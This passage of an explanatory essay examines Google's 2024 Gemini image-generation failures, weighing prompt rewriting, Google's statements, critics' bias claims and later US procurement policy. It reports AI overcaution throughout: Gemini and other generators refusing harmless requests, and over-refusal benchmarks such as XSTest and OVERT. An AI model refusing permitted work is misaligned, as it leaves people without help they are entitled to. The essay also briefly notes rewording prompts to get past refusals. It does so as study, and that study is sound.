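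*Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* also reports on the instruction itself. While discussing the steps companies take against bias, McKay writes that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had shared a prompt on LinkedIn two weeks earlier. People usually obtain such prompts by persuading a chatbot to repeat its instructions. A prompt obtained this way is weaker evidence than a leaked document, since a chatbot can paraphrase its instructions or invent them. Google does not confirm any such text in its public explanation.

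The most detailed account comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which the site Pirate Wires published on 4 March 2024. His unnamed sources described a chain of models:

1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model, whose only job is to rewrite prompts.
2. The smaller model turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, including one for "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing" and one for a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
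3. The image generator's safety check looks at the rewritten prompts for things such as self-harm, children or real people.
4. The generator draws the pictures, and a second check looks at the results before the user sees them.

Solana writes that Google had trained the smaller model on examples that a third language model produced while following a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. The training used LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. His sources also told him that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch, and one of them estimated that diversity work took "probably half" of the engineering hours.

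Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and readers cannot check his sources. The claim about engineering hours is one person's guess. The technical description is more credible because it is specific, resembles what OpenAI had admitted doing, and broadly matches other outlets' descriptions of Gemini at the time. The Decoder wrote that both Gemini and DALL·E 3 rewrote users' instructions to make the pictures more varied, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained the rewriting as an attempt to compensate for skewed training data.

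Solana's account would also explain Google's use of the word "tuning". Training a small model to rewrite prompts is tuning in the strict sense, so Raghavan could have been describing the same system without mentioning the rewriting. The account also suggests how exceptions could have been lost. Even if the long preamble included an instruction for the third model to respect history, the small model would have learned only from the examples. If few of those involved historical people, it would mostly have learned to add variety.

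The accounts don't fully agree. In Solana's chain, the rewriting happens after the chatbot has handed over the request, but the Fairchild reply reads as if the chatbot had seen the added words. Google may have changed the design during February or used both an instruction and a rewriter, or the screenshot may be misleading. Something in Gemini very likely added requests for variety to the text before Imagen 2 drew anything, but it is still uncertain whether a standing instruction, a trained rewriter or both did this.

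### A German soldier in 1943

Suppose that a rewriter has this instruction, which is invented:

> Whenever a picture includes a person, state the person's sex and ethnicity, and vary them from picture to picture.

When a user types "a German soldier in 1943", the rewriter applies the instruction because the picture will include a person. The instruction doesn't account for the words "German" or "1943", so the rewriter produces four descriptions, including "a Black man, a German soldier in 1943" and "an Asian woman, a German soldier in 1943", and the image generator draws them.

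The context is lost when the rewriter applies the instruction. The rewritten prompt still contains all the user's words, but it doesn't mark "Black man" and "Asian woman" as additions, so the generator can't give them less weight. Drawing them is the right response to the text the generator receives, because someone making a film about an imaginary war might ask for the same thing.

Without the instruction, the generator would probably have drawn white men, as most pictures of German soldiers from the period do. The same tendency makes it draw nearly every software developer as white, which reproduces a stereotype. An instruction to vary everybody suppresses that stereotype, but it also makes the pictures of the soldiers historically inaccurate.

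OpenAI's condition doesn't help here. "A German soldier in 1943" names no race and no sex, so by that test it is as underspecified as "a firefighter". A better rule asks first what the request settles:

> Work out which sexes and ethnicities the people in this picture could plausibly have, given everything in the request. Vary only what it leaves open.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a version of this step. They had a language model complete the sentence "The face of a ... is that of a ... person from ... descent", with the subject of the request in the first gap. They ran this several times for each subject and took the majority answer. For the soldier, the model should fill the other gaps with "male" and "European". Those are then fixed, so the rewriter can vary only details such as age, build and rank. For a firefighter, the model should list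 both sexes and many kinds of descent, so the rewriter varies sex and descent.

| Request | Vary everyone | Vary unless a race or sex is named | Vary only what the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| a firefighter | a range of people | a range of people | a range of people |
| a Black teacher | may change the race | a Black teacher | Black men and women |
| a pope | men and women of several races | men and women of several races | men of several races |
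| a German soldier in 1943 | men and women of several races | men and women of several races | white men |

Sorting traits into fixed and open isn't enough for every request. "A Swedish woman" fixes the sex but not the race, since Sweden has women of colour. The world's population would be a poor guide to four portraits of Swedes, so the rule also needs proportions that suit the place. The extra step also depends on the language model's knowledge, which may be wrong about an obscure army or guild but should be right about Hitler's army.

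### How a filter could refuse what the user never asked for

A safety check that runs after a prompt is rewritten applies to the rewritten text. For example, a filter meant to stop people from making racist propaganda might block requests that combine a named ethnicity with Nazi Germany. It would allow "A German soldier in 1943", but if the rewriter changed that to "A Black man, a German soldier in 1943", the filter would block it, and the user would get a refusal about ethnicity without having mentioned it. The rewriter and the filter would each have worked as intended, and the fault would lie in the order in which they ran.

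If the rewriter chose its words at random, the same request could also pass on one attempt and fail on the next. That would fit Gemini's inconsistency, including when it refused a correctly spelled request for a soldier and accepted a misspelled one. The Fairchild reply is also consistent with a rewriter, because in it Gemini refused on policy grounds and mentioned ethnicities that the user hadn't visibly requested.

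This is a conjecture. Solana's list of what the safety check looked for doesn't include ethnicity, and the Fairchild refusal may have come from the ban on pictures of real people. Google attributed the refusals to a model that had become too cautious, not to a clash between components. A filter of this kind also wouldn't explain why Gemini drew a Chinese couple but refused to draw a white one, unless it was more likely to flag the word "white" than "Chinese".

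## Google's explanation: missing exceptions and too much caution

Google's fullest explanation is Raghavan's post of 23 February 2024, in which he blamed missing exceptions in the tuning and a model that had grown too cautious. Three other senior figures, Demis Hassabis, Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin, commented over the following eight days.

### Raghavan's case

Raghavan began by saying that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid "traps" that earlier image generators had fallen into, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. He said Google varied the people in ordinary pictures, such as those of football players, because Gemini has users all over the world.

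He then described where the variety should stop. Someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should "absolutely" get an accurate picture, and so should someone who asks about people in a particular cultural or historical setting. The veterinarian example bears directly on users' complaints that Gemini would not draw white people. If Raghavan is right, Google did not intend Gemini to behave as it did.

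Google's explanation is plausible, because a picture of a Black man in Nazi uniform does nothing for diversity, and even a team devoted to diversity would have wanted to prevent it. Albergotti (2024) took this view in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, an article for the news site Semafor. He saw the episode as an attempt to reduce bias that went wrong, and believed nobody at Google had set out to make Gemini draw a female pope or treat Musk and Hitler as morally equivalent.

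The mistake is also easy to make. A team worried about generators that draw every software developer as white will probably write its guidance with prompts for developers and firefighters in mind, test it on those prompts, and like the results. Meta and Adobe released generators with similar faults, as one would expect if people working on this problem tend to overlook the same cases.

Nobody outside Google can check how the exceptions came to be missing, because the company published neither the guidance nor the training examples. The team could understandably have overlooked popes, but it is hard to understand why Gemini drew a mixed group for "a white farmer in the South". Nineteen months earlier, Google's main competitor, OpenAI, had announced an exception for requests that name a race, and a team that read the announcement would have known about this case.

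Near the end of the post, Raghavan warned that hallucinations, in which a language model makes things up, are a known problem. This is true, but they had little to do with the pictures. Gemini drew varied German soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people, not because it had made up a fact about them.

### Which failures the two causes cover

| What Gemini did | Raghavan's cause | What is left over |
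|---|---|---|
| drew German soldiers and Founding Fathers of several races | missing exceptions | very little |
| drew a mixed group for "a white farmer in the South" | missing exceptions | why Google lacked an exception that OpenAI had published |
| refused both a white person and a Black person | too much caution | when and why the caution grew |
| drew a Chinese couple but refused a white one | too much caution | why the caution depended on the race |
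| refused to write a campaign for eating more meat | perhaps too much caution, though he discussed only pictures | why it refused one side of an issue |
| would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes did more harm | none | all of it |
| ruled out misgendering someone to prevent a nuclear war | none | all of it |

The explanation works best for the historical pictures, the failures Google had already admitted on 21 February. It becomes less convincing for the failures further down the table.

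Raghavan wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", which is odd, because the feature was three weeks old and a language model does not normally change as people use it. Its behaviour changes when the company trains it further, edits its instructions or adjusts the filters around it. Raghavan didn't say when the caution developed. It could have built up through repeated rounds of tuning before launch, in which case Google released a feature that already refused harmless requests. Or it could have grown after 1 February because Google changed something, perhaps to block pictures that were starting to cause embarrassment. If so, the caution was a reaction to the first fault rather than a separate one.

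His wording also divides the blame unevenly. He attributed the missing exceptions to a failure of "our tuning", and wrote of the refusals that "the model became way more cautious than we intended", as though this had happened to the model. But Google decides how Gemini learns when to refuse, so it is equally responsible for both faults. The excessive caution may be more forgivable, because refusals are harder to control than they seem.

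### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns whatever features distinguish those requests from the ones it should answer, and some of these features are superficial. Words such as "kill", "bomb" or the name of a race appear often in harmful requests. If the training data contains few harmless requests with the same words, the model can learn to refuse requests because they contain those words, even when they are harmless.

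In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a filter on 1,000 requests containing the phrase "white people", and 900 of them are racist because the company collected them from hateful forums. A filter that refuses every request with that phrase will be right 90% of the time in training. Among the public, perhaps 10 in every 1,000 such requests are racist, so the same filter will wrongly refuse the other 990.

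Too much caution could explain why Gemini drew a Chinese couple and refused a white one, which critics took to be deliberate. The word "white" appears in white supremacist slogans, so a model trained to avoid hate speech would have seen it in hateful contexts more often than "Chinese". Gemini's warning to the user who typed "I'm proud to be half-white" fits this explanation well, because the sentence resembles a racist slogan and "I'm proud to be half-black" does not. But this is a guess about training data that only Google has seen, and it doesn't fit Crimmins's result, where Gemini refused requests for both a white person and a Black person.

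Research summarised in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) supports the general idea that refusal depends on surface features. A single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) largely controls whether it refuses, and the model represents how harmful a request is separately from this. Rephrasing a request without changing its content can also change whether the model refuses. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which is close to Raghavan's statement that Gemini had wrongly treated "very anodyne prompts as sensitive".

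Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting requests that look harmful but aren't, and counting how many a model declines. The first such test for language models, XSTest, had 250 handwritten prompts, and a later one, OR-Bench, had 80,000 written by language models. In August 2026 Jordan tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public test sets. The models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts in the older over-refusal sets, so those sets showed little difference between models. Language models have clearly improved, but the improvement may look larger than it is because the prompts are public and developers can train on them.

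A model that answers everything would have the lowest refusal rate, so a low rate is not a good result by itself. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, argues that ranking models by refusal rate puts them in the wrong order. It therefore adds 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Image generators have had less attention. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built the first large test of whether image generators refuse harmless prompts, and gave Gemini's refusals to draw white people as an example of the problem. They had a language model write prompts that sound dangerous, then removed the ones that really were. This left 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including violence, privacy and discrimination. One asks for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure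 in the video game Minecraft. Two leading generators, DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, refused to draw it. Cheng and colleagues blame such refusals partly on models judging prompts by sensitive keywords, whatever the context.

They then ran 1,800 of the harmless prompts, along with a matching set of harmful ones, through several generators. Those that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is a strong relationship, but it is based on a handful of products from around 2025, and it doesn't rule out a generator that does well on both.

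DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts touching on individual privacy when the researchers reached it through OpenAI's programming interface, and 88% when they used it through ChatGPT's website. They counted refusals a little differently in the two cases, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Most of the caution must have come from the language model and filters that OpenAI had put around the generator. Raghavan insisted that the Gemini app was also a separate product from the models underneath it, and Gemini's faults could well have been in the app alone.

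These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because Cheng and colleagues built the test from borderline cases, keeping only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, had often refused. They also tried rewording prompts to get past the refusals, which worked to some extent but often changed what the prompts meant. Rewording to add variety very likely changed the meaning of Gemini users' requests too.

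### What Hassabis, Pichai and Brin added

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 26 February that Google had wanted Gemini to show a "universal range of possibilities". According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024), he called this a "well-intended feature" that had been "applied, it turns out, too bluntly". Mobile World Live reported that he also called the failure one of the "nuances that comes with advanced AI".

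Hassabis's explanation agrees with Raghavan's on the missing exceptions, but his reported remarks don't mention the refusals. "Too bluntly" could mean that the instruction was blunt or that the model applied a careful instruction bluntly. Raghavan's wording points to the first, since he said that the tuning itself had not allowed for the exceptions. If so, the "nuances" of advanced AI had less to do with the failure than Hassabis suggested, because a much simpler program told to vary everyone would also have varied the soldiers.

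Pichai's memo to staff the next day, which Albergotti published in full, went further than either of them. Pichai grouped the Hitler answer with the soldiers as "problematic text and image responses". He conceded that Gemini's responses had shown bias, a word that doesn't appear in Raghavan's post, but he didn't say that anyone had intended it or where it came from. He promised Google would "review what happened", which suggests that the company was still working out the causes four days after Raghavan had published them.

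The memo lists remedies: structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, better evaluations and red-teaming (having testers attack a product to find its faults), and technical recommendations. Only the last is clearly about the model. The others concern what Google had asked for, who was responsible and how it had checked the result. Google seems to have seen a failure of management as well as of tuning, although Pichai gave no details of the remedies.

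Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came closest to discussing the cause of the text answers. At a hackathon on 2 March, he said that Google hadn't "fully understood why it leans left in many cases" and hadn't intended it to, according to a lightly edited transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*. He also said that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce answers that "feel far left" if people tested it deeply enough.

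Brin's admission is more informative than the official statements because it shows that, a week after the Hitler answer, Google had no confident explanation for the text failures. His defence is partly right, since Grok gave nearly the same answer about misgendering. But users got the Hitler answer by asking a single plain question, which is hardly deep testing, and ChatGPT handled the same question better.

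Brin also said the text model should already be at least 80% better on "the test cases that we've covered". Google had presumably gathered many of those cases from the complaints. A company can correct the answers to questions people have posted online without fixing whatever caused the bad answers, and a slightly different question will then bring the fault back. The figure would mean more if it came from questions Google had not used to make the corrections.

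### The view that Google rushed

Brin gave a different explanation for the pictures, saying that Google "definitely messed up" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Experts consulted for The Guardian's *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024) agreed that Google had not tested Gemini thoroughly. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, blamed a rushed launch. Albergotti said competition in generative AI had forced Google to speed up after it had slowed down as it grew.

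This view complements Raghavan's account of how the fault got into the product by attributing its presence at launch to the rush to release. It also makes the company's responsibility clearer, because a company can look for exceptions to a rule before release, even though nobody can foresee them all.

One person could have found the fault in an afternoon by asking Gemini for pictures of historical people. If it got only one in ten of these requests wrong, which is probably an underestimate, the chance of it getting fifty in a row right would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If Google's testers missed the fault, they can hardly have asked for historical people at all, and more requests for firefighters would not have revealed it.

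But Google may not have missed the problem. If Solana's sources are right about the warnings before the launch, someone had found it and Google went ahead anyway. In that case, haste could still be the reason, but more testing would not have prevented the failures, because Google would have needed someone with the authority and willingness to delay the launch.

Haste explains the text answers less well, because Bard's reply about slavery was already a public example of false balance in Google's own chatbot. Google either didn't recognize the reply as part of a general pattern or didn't fix the problem.

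### The return of people in August

Hassabis had hoped to bring the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", but it took six months. That would be a surprisingly long time if the only fault had been a few missing exceptions, especially as Meta seems to have improved its own generator over a weekend. Google may have been waiting for its next image model, Imagen 3, or may have found the exceptions hard to get right.

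On 28 August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Imagen 3 would replace the old generator and that paying users would soon be able to make pictures of people again, starting in English. It credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors. The announcement doesn't mention the missing exceptions or excessive caution that Raghavan had described.

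A technical report on the new model, *Imagen 3* (2024), compares how much the two generators varied people when a prompt asked for a person without specifying what kind. The researchers counted prompts for which every picture fell into the same category, such as all men. In a second test, they generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions.

| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose pictures all showed one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
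| Prompts whose pictures all fell in one band of skin tones | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Professions test: pictures in the lightest band of skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| Professions test: people who looked female | 30% | 36% |

The figures for Imagen 2 show that the generator Gemini was using in February, on its own, drew mostly light-skinned people and often only one sex. The variety in Gemini's pictures must therefore have come largely from something Google had added, as Solana's sources said and Albergotti thought. The figures for Imagen 3 suggest a better approach. A generator that varies people more on its own needs less correction from added instructions, so less can go wrong when someone asks for a German soldier.

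The report also says that Google now aimed for variety "within the requirements of a user prompt", a principle that would have ruled out the worst pictures. According to *Imagen 3*, testers looked for pictures that didn't match a group the user had requested, including groups with a known make-up for historical or cultural reasons, and red-teamers looked for historical inaccuracies. These tests would have caught the Founding Fathers pictures. *Imagen 3* gives percentages for the variety of the model's pictures, but it reports their accuracy in one sentence, which says that the model matched what users expected and gives no number of prompts or error rate.

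The report also addresses caution, noting that a generator that refused every request would break no safety rule but would "obviously fail to serve the needs of a user". Early testers still found plenty of refusals. HotHardware's *Google Beefs Up Imagen 3 AI Image Generation Tool* reports a warning for "smiling woman standing on the beach" in ImageFX, a separate Google tool that ran on the same model. PetaPixel's *Google Releases Powerful AI Image Generator You Can Use for Free* (2024) reports failing to get a Californian landscape in the style of the photographer Ansel Adams, but suggests asking for a dramatic black-and-white photo of an American national park, taken in 1942. If that prompt works, the filter is reacting to the photographer's name.

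The improvement reached Gemini users slowly. In November, Android Authority's *I tested Google’s fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024) reported that Gemini still would not draw "two random people dancing" for a free account. With a paid account, the reporter got people, some very realistic and some cartoonish.

None of these reporters describes asking for a pope, a Viking or a soldier of 1943, so their tests don't show whether Google had fixed the fault that made Gemini notorious. The tests are better evidence about caution, as are the measurements that Cheng and colleagues published the following year. Imagen 3 accepted the Minecraft fireworks prompt but refused 36% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy, nearly five times as many as DALL·E 3 refused through OpenAI's API.

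## The view that the outputs expressed their makers' values

Google's critics argued from the same screenshots that Gemini followed the opinions of people at Google about race, sex and politics, even where the results looked absurd. If Gemini had simply malfunctioned, they said, its errors would have gone in every direction, but they went in only one. On this view, Gemini misapplied very little of its guidance.

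### Errors in one direction

The argument is strongest when it covers the pictures, the refusals and the text together. Gemini drew Black and Asian people in German uniforms, but none of the well-known screenshots shows a white Zulu king. It drew a Black king and queen but refused to draw a white couple, and when CNN asked for "a white farmer in the South", it overrode the word "white". An instruction to vary everyone's race, whatever the request, would have changed the Black king and queen too.

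Gemini's text answers leaned the same way, against meat, oil companies and having children. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, added that Gemini called effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, a violent ideology. Nate Silver called all this "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

The critics' last point is that Google approved this behaviour. Silver wrote on 23 February that Vikings and National Hockey League players were "the base case, not an edge case", and that the real question was how a company worth $1.8 trillion had let something so predictable through.

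The one-sidedness of the errors needs explaining, but the number of screenshots adds much less to the evidence than it seems to, because the errors weren't independent. If errors were independent and equally likely to lean left or right, the chance of ten all leaning the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. But a single instruction to vary the people shown can produce thousands of odd pictures, which together amount to about one coin toss. Three separate tosses, one each for the pictures, the refusals and the text, would all land the same way one time in four. The people posting screenshots were also mostly looking for errors that leaned that way.

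### Orders, culture or fear

The critics disagreed about the cause, though they often wrote as if they agreed. Some thought Google had intended the outputs. Others blamed opinions so widely shared inside the company that nobody saw a problem, and a third group thought Google was simply afraid of bad press.

Silver's statement that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" doesn't amount to a claim of deliberate bias, though it sounds like one. A model that follows an instruction to vary the ethnicity of everyone it draws will produce Asian Vikings, whether the instruction's author wanted them or didn't think of historical figures. To show deliberate bias, a critic would need evidence that Google wanted fewer white people in pictures even where they belonged.

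On 21 February, when the complaints were only about pictures, Thompson wrote that the most generous interpretation was that Google was "scared of being criticized", and he accused it of "abject timidity". Within a week, after the text answers appeared, he dropped this explanation because openly expressing such opinions "is not timid".

He may have dropped it too quickly. Fear can produce one-sided errors if the penalties are one-sided. For two years, reporters and researchers had criticised image generators for drawing every chief executive as a white man, and nobody had embarrassed a company for drawing too few. A nervous team with no political convictions at all would have guarded against the first complaint and not thought about the second. Fear also fits the Hitler answer better than conviction does, since a member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors would say that Hitler was worse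 than Musk's memes without stopping to think. (Thompson also overstated some of his evidence. He wrote that Gemini had called libertarians morally equivalent to Stalin, when it had only declined to say which had done more harm.)

Thompson instead blamed Google's culture. He drew on Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, who argued that a company's basic assumptions become almost impossible to debate from inside, so people distort what they see to fit them. Thompson's example was Microsoft, whose staff held a mock funeral for the iPhone and the BlackBerry in 2010 to celebrate a phone system that was already doomed. Years of dominance with Windows had let them believe the new system would win. Google's dominance in search, he argued, had likewise let its staff believe that they had "not just the right but the obligation" to tell users what to think.

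This is the most plausible of the three explanations for why nobody stopped the launch, because nobody questions an assumption that the whole team shares. It doesn't require a conspiracy, and it's compatible with everything Google said about missing exceptions. But Thompson's direct evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of a video, leaked in 2018, of executives expressing dismay at the 2016 election. Google replied at the time that political bias had never influenced its products. Solana's anonymous sources also described people inside Google who noticed the problem and warned about "overdiversification". If the sources were right, those warnings had no effect, which fits a fear of speaking up better than a shared blind spot.

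Thompson's remedy went further than his diagnosis, since he wanted Google to remove employees drawn by its power to "execute their political program", along with the leaders who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". That makes sense if some employees were deliberately steering the product, but if the problem was an assumption that everyone shared, dismissing the most political employees would not remove it.

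### What the replies do and don't answer

Google denied intending to exclude any group, and its defenders pointed out that nobody at the company could have wanted racially diverse Nazis. Google surely did not intend those pictures, but the instruction behind them still expressed an opinion. Google had decided whether an image generator should reflect the world's population or typical photographs, which is a question of values.

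A better reply is that a blunt rule can produce one-sided errors even if nobody intended a bias. Suppose, to simplify, that a rewriter assigns every person in a picture at random to one of four groups, one of which is white. Asked for the Founding Fathers, it gets about three in four people wrong, and every error replaces a white man. Asked for Zulu warriors, it also gets about three in four wrong, and some of those errors replace a Black man with a white one. But American users arguing about American history will mostly ask for the Founding Fathers, so most of the errors they see will replace white men.

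Misapplied guidance accounts for the pictures reasonably well, but not for Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple when it would draw a Chinese one. That refusal needs a further cause, such as a filter that had learned to associate "white" with hate speech, or a preference among Gemini's makers.

Meta's generator and Musk's Grok made some of the same mistakes, which counts against an explanation based on Google alone. Musk's own values are unlikely to have produced Grok's mistakes. The political lean in chatbots' text has also lasted. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of the foreign press, The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never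 gave only the right-leaning side. These figures depend on how the testers defined left-leaning. If they are roughly right, the cause is something the companies share, which could be the opinions of people who work in the industry or the text that all the companies train on.

### Evidence that would settle it

Paired prompts would be the most useful way to test the outputs. A tester would request "a white couple" and "a Chinese couple" a hundred times each, with the rest of the wording unchanged, and compare how often each was refused. The tester would also request historical groups of different races. If Zulu warriors came out as racially varied as Vikings, the instruction was being applied regardless of the group. If the Zulus were all Black while the Vikings were mixed, something was treating white people differently. Users ran the first kind of comparison informally, a few requests at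 a time. Reporters' tests before the pause concentrated on historically white groups.

Paired prompts can't show what anyone intended, so an investigator would need the written guidance and the examples Google used in tuning. If the preamble included an exception for history that was lost on the way to the smaller model, that would support Google. If it instructed the model to reduce the number of white people, that would support the critics. If it never mentioned history, either culture or haste could explain the omission.

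Launch-test records would show whether testers had asked for historical figures, what they saw, and who decided to go ahead with the launch. Google has published none, and the accounts of Solana's anonymous sources are the closest substitute.

### The complaint in India

One set of paired prompts led an Indian government minister to call a Gemini reply a violation of the IT Act. Arnab Ray, a journalist, asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and asked the same about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* reports the three answers. Gemini wrote that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts called fascist, and listed reasons, including a crackdown on dissent. It called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested". It offered no view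 on Trump and suggested a Google search.

The Wire summarised Gemini's answer about Modi as a "yes", which is too strong, since Gemini attributed the charge to others. But Gemini did treat the leaders differently, and some users in India blamed a built-in leftist bias. That explanation doesn't fit the answers well, because a chatbot with a leftist bias would be unlikely to answer the question about Modi but not about Trump. The reply about Trump looks like a standard one Google had prepared for election questions, and the one about Zelenskyy looks like Gemini's usual false balance. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, also pointed out that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times, so one attempt at each question is weak evidence.

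Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, replied within twelve hours that the answer broke several provisions of the criminal code and Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for online intermediaries, which restricts what platforms may host or publish. afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses* cited an Indian Express report that the government planned to send Google a notice. The South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* reported that Google told an Indian newspaper it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

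The government then issued an advisory to AI platforms, a few months before an election. According to the Internet Governance Project, it warned them not to permit bias or discrimination or threaten the electoral process, and required them to report what they had done. Chandrasekhar was objecting to an answer that criticised the head of his own government, so his complaint is poor evidence of what Google's staff believed.

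### The subpoena

The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee suspected instead that the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to suppress speech. On 6 March 2025 it subpoenaed Alphabet and Pichai for their communications with that administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Gets House GOP Subpoena on Alleged Censorship* (2025). The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, also wrote to 16 companies involved in AI, including Alphabet, to ask whether officials had "coerced or colluded" with them. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies.

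These documents could show whether officials asked Google to tune Gemini in some direction. If they did, the values in the outputs were partly the government's. But the subpoena asks for correspondence with officials, and it is Google's instructions to its own model that would settle the argument about Gemini. The subpoenas were still in force in March 2026, when the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reminded ten companies that the subpoenas also covered communications with foreign governments. By then the committee had turned its attention to the European Union.

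### The executive order on "woke AI"

The critics' reading became American policy on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14319. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, opens with three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

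The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traces the historical pictures it mentions to Gemini and Meta's Imagine. The order's other two examples closely match exchanges that users and reporters had with Gemini.

Trump also wrote that the first model behaved as it did because its makers had trained it "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). This is close to, if not the same as, the claim of deliberate bias, and the order contains no evidence for it beyond the outputs.

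The order tells agencies to buy only language models that its developers built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, give priority to historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

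A picture of a Black Founding Father would fail the order's requirement of historical accuracy, whatever anyone intended. The order's ban on encoding judgements depends on intent, so if Google's account is true, the company did not break it. Google might also have met the exception to the ban if it had published its diversity instruction for users to read. However, the order defines a language model as one that produces text, so its main rule does not cover image generators, even though two of its three examples are about images.

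The Hitler answer is the awkward case because the question asked for a judgement, so it isn't clearly a request for "factual information or analysis", and a reply that refuses to take sides between Hitler and a man who posts memes is certainly neutral. A company that trained its chatbot to satisfy the second principle by never taking sides would get more answers like it.

### From the order to the contracts

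In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the office's director, told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. It dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second principle. For image tools, agencies need to use the guidance only "where practicable". The memo exempts national security systems but encourages them to comply, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

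Vought's list of what an agency may ask for includes much of the evidence missing in Gemini's case: system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, red-teaming results, and bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. An agency with Gemini's system prompt and the results of such tests could have made much progress towards choosing between Google's account and its critics'. But this evidence is optional, and the minimum an agency must ask for is a usage policy, a summary document about the model, help for users and a way for them to complain.

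Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that vendors would assess their own compliance and that agencies had to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation had joined others in warning the government that Grok broke the order's standard, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok campaigns for stricter rules and gives examples rather than a count, but her point is fair, because a neutrality rule that officials enforce against only one kind of lean has the same fault they accuse Gemini of.

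The companies objected for other reasons. According to 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, told the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, that its draft contract terms relied on vague standards. The alliance also said that a model which produces probable answers can't promise perfect accuracy. The GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

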